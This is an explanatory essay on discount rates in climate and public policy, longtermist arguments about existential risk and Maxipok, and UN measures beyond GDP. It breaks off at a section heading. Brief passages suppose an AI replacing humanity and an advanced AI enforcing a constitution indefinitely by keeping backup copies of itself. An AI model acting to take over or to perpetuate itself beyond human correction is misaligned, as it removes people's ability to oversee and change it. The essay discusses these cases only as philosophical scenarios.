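In 2006, Nicholas Stern's review for the British government called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus recommended modest cuts at first and steeper ones later. Much of the disagreement between the two economists came from their different discount rates.

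| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth in consumption (*g*) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate (*r*) | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years | $249 billion | $4.7 billion |

Stern's figures justify spending up to $249 billion today to prevent that damage, 53 times as much as Nordhaus's do. When Nordhaus put Stern's δ and η into his own climate model, the model's optimal carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold.

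Pure time preference explains only part of the gap, though it got most of the attention. If we start with Stern's figures and change only δ to Nordhaus's value, the $249 billion falls to $63 billion. Changing only η lowers it to $70 billion, and changing only the growth rate lowers it to $125 billion.

Nordhaus chose δ and η so that the discount rate would match the returns people actually get on investments. If capital earns 5.5% a year, $4.7 billion invested now will grow to $1 trillion in a century. On this view, we shouldn't spend $249 billion on preventing damage when a much smaller fund could compensate the victims in full. This is a strong argument if someone really will set up the fund and keep every later government from spending it, but otherwise the victims will suffer the damage without compensation.

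It is also unclear which market return to use. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent review for the British Treasury, found that long-dated government bonds were yielding about 2% above inflation in June 2026. Shares are expected to return about five percentage points more because they are riskier. Nordhaus's 5.5% is closer to the return on shares, and using it makes sense if the benefits of climate policy are largest when the economy is doing well. If they are largest when it is doing badly, as with insurance, the rate should be lower than the yield on safe government bonds.

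### Which parts of the dispute are ethical?

Future growth is an empirical question, but nobody can forecast it a century ahead with any confidence, and it can completely change the conclusion. If climate change or something else makes people 1% poorer each year, then with δ at 0.1% and η at 2, the discount rate is −1.9%, and $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is equivalent to $6.8 trillion today. Average growth can also be misleading, because the farmers who lose their land to the sea may be poorer than the average person is now.

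The elasticity η is partly empirical, since it describes how much wellbeing people get from money, but economists also use it to express how much priority the poor should have. In the second sense, Nordhaus's higher η implies more concern for poor people, and it leads to less spending on the future only because he expects future people to be rich.

A government should presumably care about inequality between generations about as much as inequality within one, but Britain's guidance used an η of 1 for comparisons over time and 1.3 for comparisons between people alive today. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both. An η of 1.25 means that a pound does 2.4 times as much good for someone with half the income.

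The remaining parameter, δ, is mostly an ethical matter. Stern's main argument is that a person's date of birth is no better a reason to discount her wellbeing than her place of birth. One reply is that we may give more weight to people close to us, which one philosopher in a survey described below thought acceptable and sometimes even required. But time is a poor measure of closeness. Many people care much more about their grandchildren than about strangers alive today, even though their grandchildren will outlive most of those strangers by decades. Concern for people close to us also fades out after a few generations, whereas a constant δ makes people born in 500 years count for far more than people born in 1,000 years.

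Partha Dasgupta raised the more troubling objection that a low δ may require enormous sacrifices from people alive now. Suppose all capital earns 4% and saving is the only source of growth. The Ramsey rule then implies that consumption should grow at (*r* − δ)/η, which is 3.9% on Stern's figures. To grow that fast, society would have to reinvest 3.9/4, or 97.5%, of its output.

Few people would accept that. But raising η to 3 while leaving δ at 0.1% lowers saving to about 33%, so we can avoid the absurd result by giving more weight to the poorer generation, which here is ours, instead of discounting anyone's wellbeing. The example also leaves out new technology, which would make later generations richer even if we saved less.

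### Extinction as a reason to discount

Stern set δ at 0.1% to allow for the chance that future people won't exist, not because he was slightly impatient. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct each year, its chance of surviving *t* years is 0.999ᵗ. We find expected total wellbeing by multiplying each year's wellbeing by this probability and adding up the results. This is almost exactly the same calculation as discounting at 0.1%, but it treats everyone who actually lives as equally important.

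If δ comes entirely from extinction risk, a value of 0.1% implies about a 10% chance of extinction within 100 years, and Nordhaus's 1.5% implies a 77% chance. Defending his figure this way would therefore require extreme pessimism.

Even a small δ has a large effect over the timescales on which humanity could survive. If wellbeing stayed constant forever, a δ of 0.1% per year would make the entire future worth as much as about 1,000 undiscounted years, even though Earth might stay habitable for a billion years. A δ of 1.5% would reduce this to about 67 years.

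A constant risk is also a strong assumption. Suppose we think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero. The average is 0.1%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 50%, compared with about one in 22,000 if the risk is certain to be 0.1%. And if a policy changes the risk, a fixed δ leaves out the effect we want to evaluate.

British practice shows how easily people can mix up different kinds of disaster. Besides δ, the old 3.5% rate contained a 1% allowance for "catastrophic risk". Freeman and Groom point out that this combined existential risk, the risk of individual deaths and the risk of projects becoming obsolete, without specifying how much each contributed. They recommend keeping the 1%, but as an allowance for most projects paying off best in good times. They treat severe economic disasters separately and *subtract* 0.5% for them. Investing now is less valuable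 if a disaster will kill everyone, because nobody will benefit, but more valuable if it will leave people alive but poor, because they will need the help.

### Why it is hard to treat endless generations equally

If we reject pure time preference, we might set δ to zero and add up everyone's wellbeing. This works if humanity has a known end date. But economists usually model the future as endless. The sum is then infinite whether every generation has a wellbeing of 1 or 2, even though the second is obviously better.

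The problem is deeper than adding, because Pareto and anonymity themselves conflict when there are infinitely many generations. Compare these futures, where each number is one generation's wellbeing:

- A: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- B: 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

B is better than A by Pareto, since the second generation gains and nobody loses. But both futures contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can turn A into B by rearranging the generations. Anonymity therefore implies that they are equally good.

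Most theorists respond by weakening anonymity so that it covers only swaps among a finite number of generations. This removes the contradiction, because turning A into B means moving infinitely many generations. The weaker principle still rules out discounting, because discounting ranks (1, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, …), and these differ only by a swap of two generations.

Even this modest form of equality conflicts with some reasonable-looking conditions. Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that these conditions lead to impatience, although impatience is not one of them. They include continuity (small changes in wellbeing make only small changes in the ranking) and separability between periods. His most distinctive condition, stationarity, is that if two futures have the same first period, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change their ranking. With a strong enough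 version of separability, futures have to be ranked by a discounted sum.

In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that no complete ranking of endless futures can satisfy Pareto, continuity and the weaker anonymity together. Continuity is the least obviously moral of these conditions, but giving it up isn't enough if we want a numerical objective. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no way of assigning a number to each endless future, so that better futures get higher numbers, satisfies both Pareto and the weaker anonymity. This holds even if each generation's wellbeing can only be 0 or 1. The proof goes roughly as follows.

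1. Put all the fractions between 0 and 1 in a list and give one to each generation. For any number *r* between 0 and 1, let X(*r*) be the future in which generations whose fraction is below *r* have wellbeing 1 and the others have 0.
2. Let Y(*r*) be the same future except that the first generation with 0 now has 1. By Pareto, Y(*r*) gets a higher number than X(*r*), so there is a gap between their two values.
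3. Take any larger number, *s*. Compared with X(*r*), the future X(*s*) raises infinitely many generations from 0 to 1, while Y(*r*) raises only one. After swapping at most two generations, X(*s*) is at least as good as Y(*r*) for everyone and better for some. So the gap for *s* lies entirely above the gap for *r*.
4. Every number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as there are numbers between 0 and 1. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more numbers than fractions, so the objective can't exist.

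Without discounting, the expected sum of future wellbeing is infinite if we give any chance at all to civilisation lasting forever at a constant level of wellbeing. If we are certain that humanity will end, there is a good case that the sum is finite. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable, and a constant risk of extinction keeps the expected sum finite even if we have no end date in mind.

### Ways around the theorems

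We can compare futures by their running totals instead of giving each future a number. The overtaking criterion ranks one future above another if its total is higher from some date onwards. A future of 2s then ranks above a future of 1s, and Pareto and the weaker anonymity both hold. But the criterion can't rank some pairs of futures. The future (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) has totals of 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, …, while (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) has totals of 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …, so neither total ever stays higher. The ranking also depends on the order in which generations live, which impartial people might have hoped to ignore.

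A more cautious approach is to accept only the rankings that follow from Pareto and the weaker anonymity, but this leaves many options unranked. Suppose the present generation's wellbeing can fall from 5 to 4 so that every later generation's rises from 5 to 6. The two principles don't rank this sacrifice above doing nothing, because no rearrangement gets rid of the 4, even though the sacrifice looks well worth making. We could also compare total wellbeing over a finite number of generations, as long as nobody after them is worse off. The first two generations then have 10 in total either way, and everyone later gains, so the sacrifice is an improvement. But if a policy keeps helping some generations and harming others forever, this rule may give no ranking either.

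Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there are complete rankings that satisfy Pareto and the weaker form of anonymity. But William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can write one down explicitly, so a government could never use one.

Graciela Chichilnisky proposed in 1996 that neither the present nor the distant future should alone determine how outcomes are ranked. Her criterion is a weighted average of a discounted sum of wellbeing and the level of wellbeing that society approaches in the very long run. A permanent loss therefore matters however late it comes, whereas pure discounting can give it negligible weight. The criterion still violates anonymity, because the discounted part favours earlier generations.

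Following her criterion can also mean putting off a sacrifice forever. Suppose everyone has 10, but if one generation accepts 5, all later generations will have 12. Suppose also that the discounted part of the criterion counts each generation half as much as the one before. If the present generation makes the sacrifice, its loss lowers the discounted part by 5, while the later gains raise it by only 2, so leaving the sacrifice to the next generation improves this part. The long-run part rises by the same amount whichever generation makes the sacrifice, as long as one does. Each generation therefore does better by the criterion if it leaves the sacrifice to the next, but if they all do this, nobody ever makes it.

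### What economists and philosophers recommend

*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 experts, mostly economists, on what discount rate governments should use for risk-free long-term projects. The median answer was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. An earlier version (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) reported a mean of 2.27% and a range from 0 to 10%. Over 90% of the experts would accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

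The experts also gave separate estimates for each part of the Ramsey rule. The medians were 0.5% for δ, 1 for η and 1.6% for growth, which gives a discount rate of 2.1%. The most common answer for δ was zero. The close match with 2% is partly coincidence, because most of the experts didn't use the simple rule to choose their recommended rate. Many wanted to allow for uncertainty, for the rising value of scarce things such as nature, or for other ethical approaches.

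Two people who use discount rates within the widely accepted range can still differ by a factor of seven in how they value the same future damage. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth $370 billion today at a rate of 1%, but only $52 billion at 3%.

Economists have no special authority on whether to discount wellbeing, so the same team surveyed philosophers who work on discounting. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found that the philosophers, as a group, also strongly supported a 2% discount rate. Putting the philosophers' views into an updated version of Nordhaus's model produced climate policies in line with the United Nations' targets. The survey included only 29 philosophers, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, and they disagreed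 with the economists about how ethics should enter the analysis. Still, the finding is useful to governments, because they can adopt a rate near 2% without first settling which reasons justify it.

Freeman and Groom ran another survey for the Treasury in 2026. Many respondents expected consumption growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century, and they strongly favoured lower discount rates for more distant benefits.

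### Why the rate should fall over time

Uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for the far future. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A pound next year is worth 97p today on average, which corresponds to a rate of about 3%. A pound in 100 years is worth 37p today at 1% and less than a penny at 5%. The average is about 19p, which corresponds to a rate of only 1.7%. The high rate makes the distant future almost worthless, so nearly all its expected value comes from the possibility that the low rate is right.

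Britain has used declining discount rates since 2003. Freeman and Groom recalculated the decline from British consumption data going back to 1830 and found a drop of about 0.75 percentage points over a century, somewhat smaller than in the existing guidance.

### The rates governments use now

Britain cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in the October 2026 Budget. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. The Treasury updated its manual for judging public spending, *The Green Book* (2013), on 28 October to reflect the new rate.

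Freeman and Groom's 3% is the sum of a 2% risk-free rate and a 1% allowance for risk. They kept δ at 0.5%, although CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* had argued for zero. They also recommended dropping a test that the Treasury used for projects lasting more than 50 years, in which officials repeated the calculation without pure time preference. Officials would instead show the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people could discuss fairness between generations separately. This is clearer in principle, but a minister who sees only the final figure may not notice how much it depends on δ.

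The United States has moved in the other direction. In 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted a central rate of 2% for regulations, as the journal article *Circular A-4* (2025) explains. It had used 3% alongside 7%, an estimate of the return on private capital. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB withdrew the new guidance in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, with its 3% and 7% rates. However, the 2003 guidance lets agencies try a lower rate as an extra test when a rule affects future generations.

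That April, OMB director Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also restored the 1992 guidance on public investment, which has a standard rate of 7%. OMB (2026) lists much lower rates for leases and similar decisions, from 3.4% to 4.1% before adjusting for inflation. *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs*, a notice from the same office, rules out using these rates for regulations or for cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

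The table applies these rates to a benefit of 1 trillion, in pounds or dollars, that arrives in 100 years.

| Rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| US, 7% | 1.2 billion |
| US, 3% | 52 billion |
| US, 2% (withdrawn in 2025) | 138 billion |
| UK before October 2026, 3.5% falling to 2.5% | 51 billion |
| UK before October 2026, without pure time preference | 77 billion |
| Freeman and Groom's schedule, 3% falling to 2.25% | 78 billion |
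| Freeman and Groom's schedule for protection against disasters, 1.5% falling to 0.75% | 339 billion |

The last row is for programmes such as pandemic preparedness, which help most when society is in trouble. Freeman and Groom note that climate economists have long used similar reasoning to justify cutting emissions.

A discount rate affects only the benefits that officials decide to count, so if an agency leaves out the damage from carbon dioxide, it makes no difference whether the rate is 2% or 7%. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) normally counts only effects on UK residents, and looks 60 years ahead for infrastructure. *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes guidance that sidelines the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide.

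Freeman and Groom would abandon standard discount rates for anything more than 125 years away, because small errors in the rate compound. A benefit 300 years away is valued more than four times as highly at a rate of 2% as at 2.5%. They recommend estimating the effects on wellbeing directly, which would require officials to say what they are trying to maximise.

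## Maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe

A discount rate can account for the risk of extinction, but only as a fixed quantity. Some philosophers think people who care about the whole future should mainly try to reduce that risk, along with the risk of other permanent disasters. If they are right, we can put off deciding which future would be best and concentrate on keeping a good one possible.

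### Why safety matters more than speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses by not yet having spread to the stars. It considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
3. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second or less. Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the supercluster 10³⁸.
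4. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

Anyone who doubts that simulated people would have experiences can count biological humans instead. With 10 billion of them around each star, the loss is still more than 10 trillion lives per second.

Although these numbers seem to make faster technological progress the most urgent goal, Bostrom concludes that reducing extinction risk matters more, because a delay would take away only a small part of the future and extinction would take away all of it. Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of reaching the stars and would flourish there for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years lowers the expected years of flourishing by 1%, while raising the chance of success to 81% increases them by 1.25%. Since galaxies last for billions of years, he says that cutting the risk by one percentage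 point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This comparison depends on how long the future could last, and would hold even if the future contained far fewer people.

The phrase "astronomical waste" originally referred to the value lost through delay. Many later writers use it for what we would lose through extinction, as the reference article *Astronomical waste* points out.

### A target that many moral views share

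Bostrom reduced his conclusion to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" He has also stated it as a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

People with different objectives can follow the rule, which is part of its appeal. Happiness, knowledge, art and friendship all depend on someone existing. Bostrom argues that his conclusion holds for people who value noble character or beauty as well as pleasure, provided they don't discount the future heavily and some important part of what they value keeps adding up as the population grows.

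The case is weaker if we care only about people alive now. When he wrote, extinction would have taken about 40 years from each of six billion people, which is terrible but comparable to the toll of poverty and disease. If medicine advances quickly, some of those people might live long enough to benefit from settling space. They would then have an enormous stake in humanity's survival, but also a reason to hurry, since they could die of old age first. On the total view, safety should always take priority over speed. People who give priority to preventing suffering may reject the objective altogether.

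People also agree less about avoiding existential catastrophe than they seem to, because the term includes any permanent and drastic loss of potential, and what counts as a loss depends on the objective. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalists who might want most of the cosmos to remain an eternal nature reserve. On the total view, that would waste almost all of the cosmos's potential. Each side could regard the other's OK outcome as an existential catastrophe, even though both want to prevent extinction.

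### When a safer future is worse

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought separates what Maxipok counts from what it ignores. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the expected value of the future is P × K. Now compare an action, *x*, with a baseline, *b*, in which we waste our time and money. The action changes expected value by PxKx − PbKb. Adding and subtracting PxKb gives

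ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

Suppose small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the chance that this happens is 1%. A strong world government would remove the risk. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without this government has a value of 1, then:

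- existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01
- trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The total is −0.04, so the world government makes the future worse in expectation. It is still the right choice under maxipok, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe. The government would be an improvement only if the risk it removed were above 5%.

A single example can't refute a rule of thumb, and Maxipok could still be good advice if trajectory impacts are small in most of the decisions that matter for the far future. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* suggests that its supporters implicitly assume this because they accept Dichotomy, the premise that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or extremely good, whatever we do. If so, we can improve the future only by moving probability from the bad group to the good one. Bostrom himself wrote that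 the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into two such groups.

The good futures would have to be very close in value. A future with 95% of the best possible value is near-best by most standards, but in the example that 5% shortfall outweighs a 1% risk of extinction.

### Would good civilisations all become excellent ones?

Bostrom suggested that many good-enough civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. Forethought compares this to gravity. An object passing a planet either escapes or falls in, and similarly a civilisation that achieves 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%.

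One argument for expecting this is economic. As we get richer, each extra pound we spend on ourselves benefits us less, but the value we place on each extra pound spent on doing good may fall more slowly. Suppose Ana's utility is ln(*x*) + *y*/1,000,000, where *x* is the number of pounds she spends on herself and *y* the number she spends on doing good. With less than £1 million, she spends it all on herself. With £1 billion, she spends £1 million on herself and the other 99.9% on doing good. If future people are immensely rich, they could spend most of their resources on doing good even if they are only weakly altruistic.

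But people can have endless appetites for other things. Forethought mentions someone who collects galaxies as others collect stamps, and someone who builds ever more temples to a favourite god. Competition can have the same effect. A person who wants to be the richest in the world will be satisfied once she is, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

A dictator who never dies is an even harder case. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments because he suspects they would change his mind. Even if honest reflection would lead people to the same values, powerful people can refuse to reflect.

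### Is a near-best future easy to reach?

Dichotomy might also be true because value has a ceiling that almost any decent civilisation would approach. The ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that the world isn't near it already, or there would be little to gain from survival.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much of the best feasible future's value we would get if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half that value. A moral view is *fussy* if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely (say, below 1%) at that level of effort, and *easygoing* if it implies that many likely futures would be mostly-great.

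| View | What a mostly-great future requires | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Linear value | Most reachable galaxies, used in almost exactly the best way | Fussy |
| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | Much the same, if there are many distant civilisations | Fussy |
| Ceiling on humanity's contribution, goods and bads scored separately | Almost nothing bad, perhaps less than one star system in 10²² | Fussy |
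| Ceiling on humanity's contribution, goods and bads scored jointly | A modest surplus of good over bad | Easygoing |

On a linear view, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value. A ceiling therefore supports Dichotomy only in the last case. Even then, if there is no limit to how bad things can get, the values of possible futures could vary enormously below zero.

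### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Another defence of Dichotomy starts from the premise that near-best futures are hard to reach. Suppose one use of matter and energy produces over a thousand times as much value as nearly all the others people might choose. Forethought calls the product of that use "valorium". If hedonism is true, valorium might be whichever computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. The future would then be either wonderful or almost worthless by comparison, depending on whether civilisation makes valorium.

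Whether this premise is true depends on how good the likely uses of resources are, and the evidence on that is mixed. Even if most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, the likely ones may not be. Most possible arrangements of metal aren't cars, for example, but carmakers deliberately produce the ones that are.

Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our sense of brightness or loudness grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly.

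Forethought also imagines a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble. The gamble gives you a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience any being could have, and otherwise ten years that feel neutral. If the best possible experience is more than a thousand times as good as your own best moments, the gamble has the higher expected value. Most of us would probably prefer the guarantee, but we may be bad at imagining such experiences. Natural selection favoured extreme pain more than extreme joy, since an animal can lose everything in a minute but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Minds designed differently might feel joys as intense as our worst pains. Forethought remains agnostic about whether the best possible experience is over a thousand times as good as our best moments.

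Even if the premise is true, different groups may control different parts of space. Suppose valorium is worth 1 per galaxy and everything else is worth 0.001, and people who want to make valorium control 30% of the galaxies. The future is then worth about 0.30 per galaxy on average, which is neither worthless nor near-best. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising their share to 31% adds 0.008 to this figure's expected value, while raising the chance of survival to 81% adds 0.003.

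Uncertainty about Dichotomy also weakens the case for Maxipok. In the world government example, suppose we think there is a 50% chance that Dichotomy is true and the 5% loss would disappear in the long run. The expected loss is then 2.5%, which outweighs the 1% risk. The government would look like an improvement only if we were over 80% confident in Dichotomy.

This calculation assumes that the stakes are the same whether or not Dichotomy is true. Someone might argue that we should act as if valorium exists, because the best futures would then be far better than we would otherwise think. But the same reasoning favours a theory on which the best use of resources is 100,000 times better than the rest, and even more strongly one on which it is 10 billion times better. Unless our confidence in these theories falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme ones will determine what we do.

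### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. *Flourishing* is how good we should expect the future to be if we avoid one, as a share of the best feasible value. He suggests 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which he says are close to his own views.

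| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making the future as good as feasible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |

In the middle row, increasing flourishing from 10% to 12.5% does as much good as eliminating every existential risk this century. The gains in the fourth column are less realistic than they look, because they require a future at the 99.99th percentile. Comparing small changes is more useful. One extra percentage point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as one extra percentage point of survival.

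The 10% figure also implies that an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed future of the kind we should expect if we survive. Anyone who rejects that gamble should give flourishing a higher score, which will shrink the ratio.

The two factors may not be independent. MacAskill and Philip Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. Flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2% if it is well run, compared with 1% and 38% if it is badly run. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but most catastrophes we could prevent would happen in the badly run world, where flourishing would be low even if we survived. Making survival certain then adds only 0.0038, about a fifth of the 0.02 in the table.

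### How a single flaw could ruin a good future

MacAskill's low figure for flourishing relies partly on the idea that a future must do well in every important respect. History gives this some support. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, often without seeing that these were wrong. Today religious conservatives, environmentalists and animal advocates all think a moral catastrophe is under way, though they disagree about what it is.

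Moorhouse and MacAskill use their multiplication model to estimate how rare very good futures would be. They assume five independent factors, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average value of the future is about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures are below 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is only 0.48.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the five scores are independent. A civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be good at sharing out resources and understanding wellbeing. If all five scores always moved together, the average value would be about 0.17. About 13% of futures would be above 0.5, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 in the original model.

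The number of factors matters too. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* observes that with hundreds of factors, improving the future would seem astronomically more important than surviving. With 100 factors, the average value is below 10⁻³⁰. Splitting one factor into two, such as physical and mental health, would halve the average without changing anything about the world. So we can't use the model to estimate how likely a single flaw is to ruin the future.

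### Futures that are worse than nothing

The same commentary objects that the model has no negative scores, although a civilisation could spread suffering wildlife across space or mistreat vast numbers of digital minds. Harms need to be subtracted rather than given negative scores, because two negative scores multiply to give a positive number, and a future with two moral disasters could then count as good.

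In the two-factor formula, raising the chance of survival increases expected value only if flourishing is positive, as MacAskill and Trammell assume. If we expect surviving futures to be bad on balance, with flourishing at −10%, then raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% lowers expected value from −0.08 to −0.10. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says that the essays set negative futures aside to keep the argument focused, not because they are very unlikely or unimportant. He also warns against thinking of a low score as a bleak world, since a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could still be far happier and freer than the present.

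### Can we do anything about it?

MacAskill thinks the best argument against working on flourishing is that we may not know how to improve it. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules on who owns distant star systems need wide agreement. Some improvements also conflict with people's interests, such as giving rights to digital minds whose owners would rather exploit them. Other problems may arise so late that early work is irrelevant.

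It should be easier to win support for survival than for using other galaxies well, because nearly everyone wants to live and nobody has a comparable personal interest in how those galaxies are used. Judging by how much Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of death, the country should be willing to spend over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in it dies.

MacAskill and Trammell count this in favour of flourishing, because each additional person may achieve more when so few work on it. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so the two roughly cancel out. They put the scale of the problem at around 100 times that of survival. Taken literally, these guesses imply that work on flourishing does about 100 times as much good as work on survival. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that it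 has at least comparable priority, which seems wise given how rough the guesses are.

The main evidence offered for optimism is that preventing AI takeover and engineered pandemics looked hopeless a decade ago, and both fields now have many capable organisations. But we remember those fields because they grew, so we can't use them to estimate how often such efforts fail.

A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* questions whether we should aim at a near-best future at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching one to sailing to a small island. The participant would rather improve the ship, so that society reliably moves towards better waters even if it never finds the island. The two approaches may lead to similar actions, because MacAskill's own priority is to help society get better at steering itself.

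### Do the effects last?

Empires, religions and constitutions have all changed beyond recognition, so the effects of anything we do now, even real improvements, might disappear within a few thousand years. If extinction is the only permanent change, we should concentrate on survival.

That conclusion differs from Maxipok. Forethought points out that if an AI replaced humanity and built its own civilisation, something that began with humans would still exist. People who think nobody can predict how good one civilisation will be compared with another have no reason to prevent that replacement for the sake of the far future.

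Human extinction may not leave the universe empty. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would be more likely than not to build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. If we put both chances at 50%, there is only a 25% chance that our part of the cosmos would stay empty. If the replacements would be as good as us, preventing extinction is therefore worth 75% less than it would be if nobody could replace us. To value it more highly, we have to judge that our civilisation would be better than theirs, which is the kind of judgement the sceptic says we can't make.

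MacAskill also argues that the future could be much more stable than the past. Rulers have always died, and their successors have had different ideas. An advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, keeping backup copies of itself and checking its goals against the original version. People might choose their descendants' values or stop ageing. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them.

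One reader, commenting on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, doubts that a single culture could dominate many star systems, because messages can't travel faster than light. This delay is a serious obstacle to ruling from a central capital, but it matters less if every settlement carries its own copy of the same AI. Nobody knows whether such copies would stay the same for millions of years.

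Even if a change is permanent, we still need to know whether it makes the future better or worse. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* gives the example of immortality, which could keep tyrants in power forever or produce people with thousands of years of accumulated wisdom. Forethought's example of global dictatorship is clearer, since people who seize that much power are more likely than average to be cruel or narcissistic.

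When we can't tell which permanent arrangement would be best, we can try to postpone the choice. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and treaties that expire unless governments renew them. These measures should help under many different objectives, although delay is risky if the people who ignore the ban are the ones we would least want to control those resources.

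Forethought would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", meaning events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include threats of extinction, but also the legal status of digital minds and the design of a world government. The broader goal is harder to agree on, because people have to estimate how good different surviving futures would be. Two countries could agree that a world government would prevent a deadly pandemic and still disagree about whether life under it would be 5% worse or 5% better.

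## The United Nations search for measures beyond GDP

Anyone who wants to improve the future, and not just secure it, has to say what makes one society better than another. Governments at the United Nations are negotiating over a version of this question as they look for measures of progress to use alongside gross domestic product (GDP), roughly the market value of what a country produces in a year.

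Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that such figures are a poor guide to wellbeing, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), the former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, point out in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* that GDP rises when people fell a forest or clean up an oil spill, but not when a parent looks after a child.

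In 2024, UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future, which called for a group of experts to propose new measures and for governments to then discuss them. The group of 14 was chaired by the economists Nora Lustig and Kaushik Basu, who co-wrote the 2003 theorem about endless generations. It published its proposal in May 2026, and talks between governments began the same month. The United Nations (2026) announced that the talks would resume on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, starting with consultations and leading to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Such resolutions don't generally bind governments, but this one could influence how they draw up budgets and who qualifies for cheap development loans.

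### Thirty-one indicators

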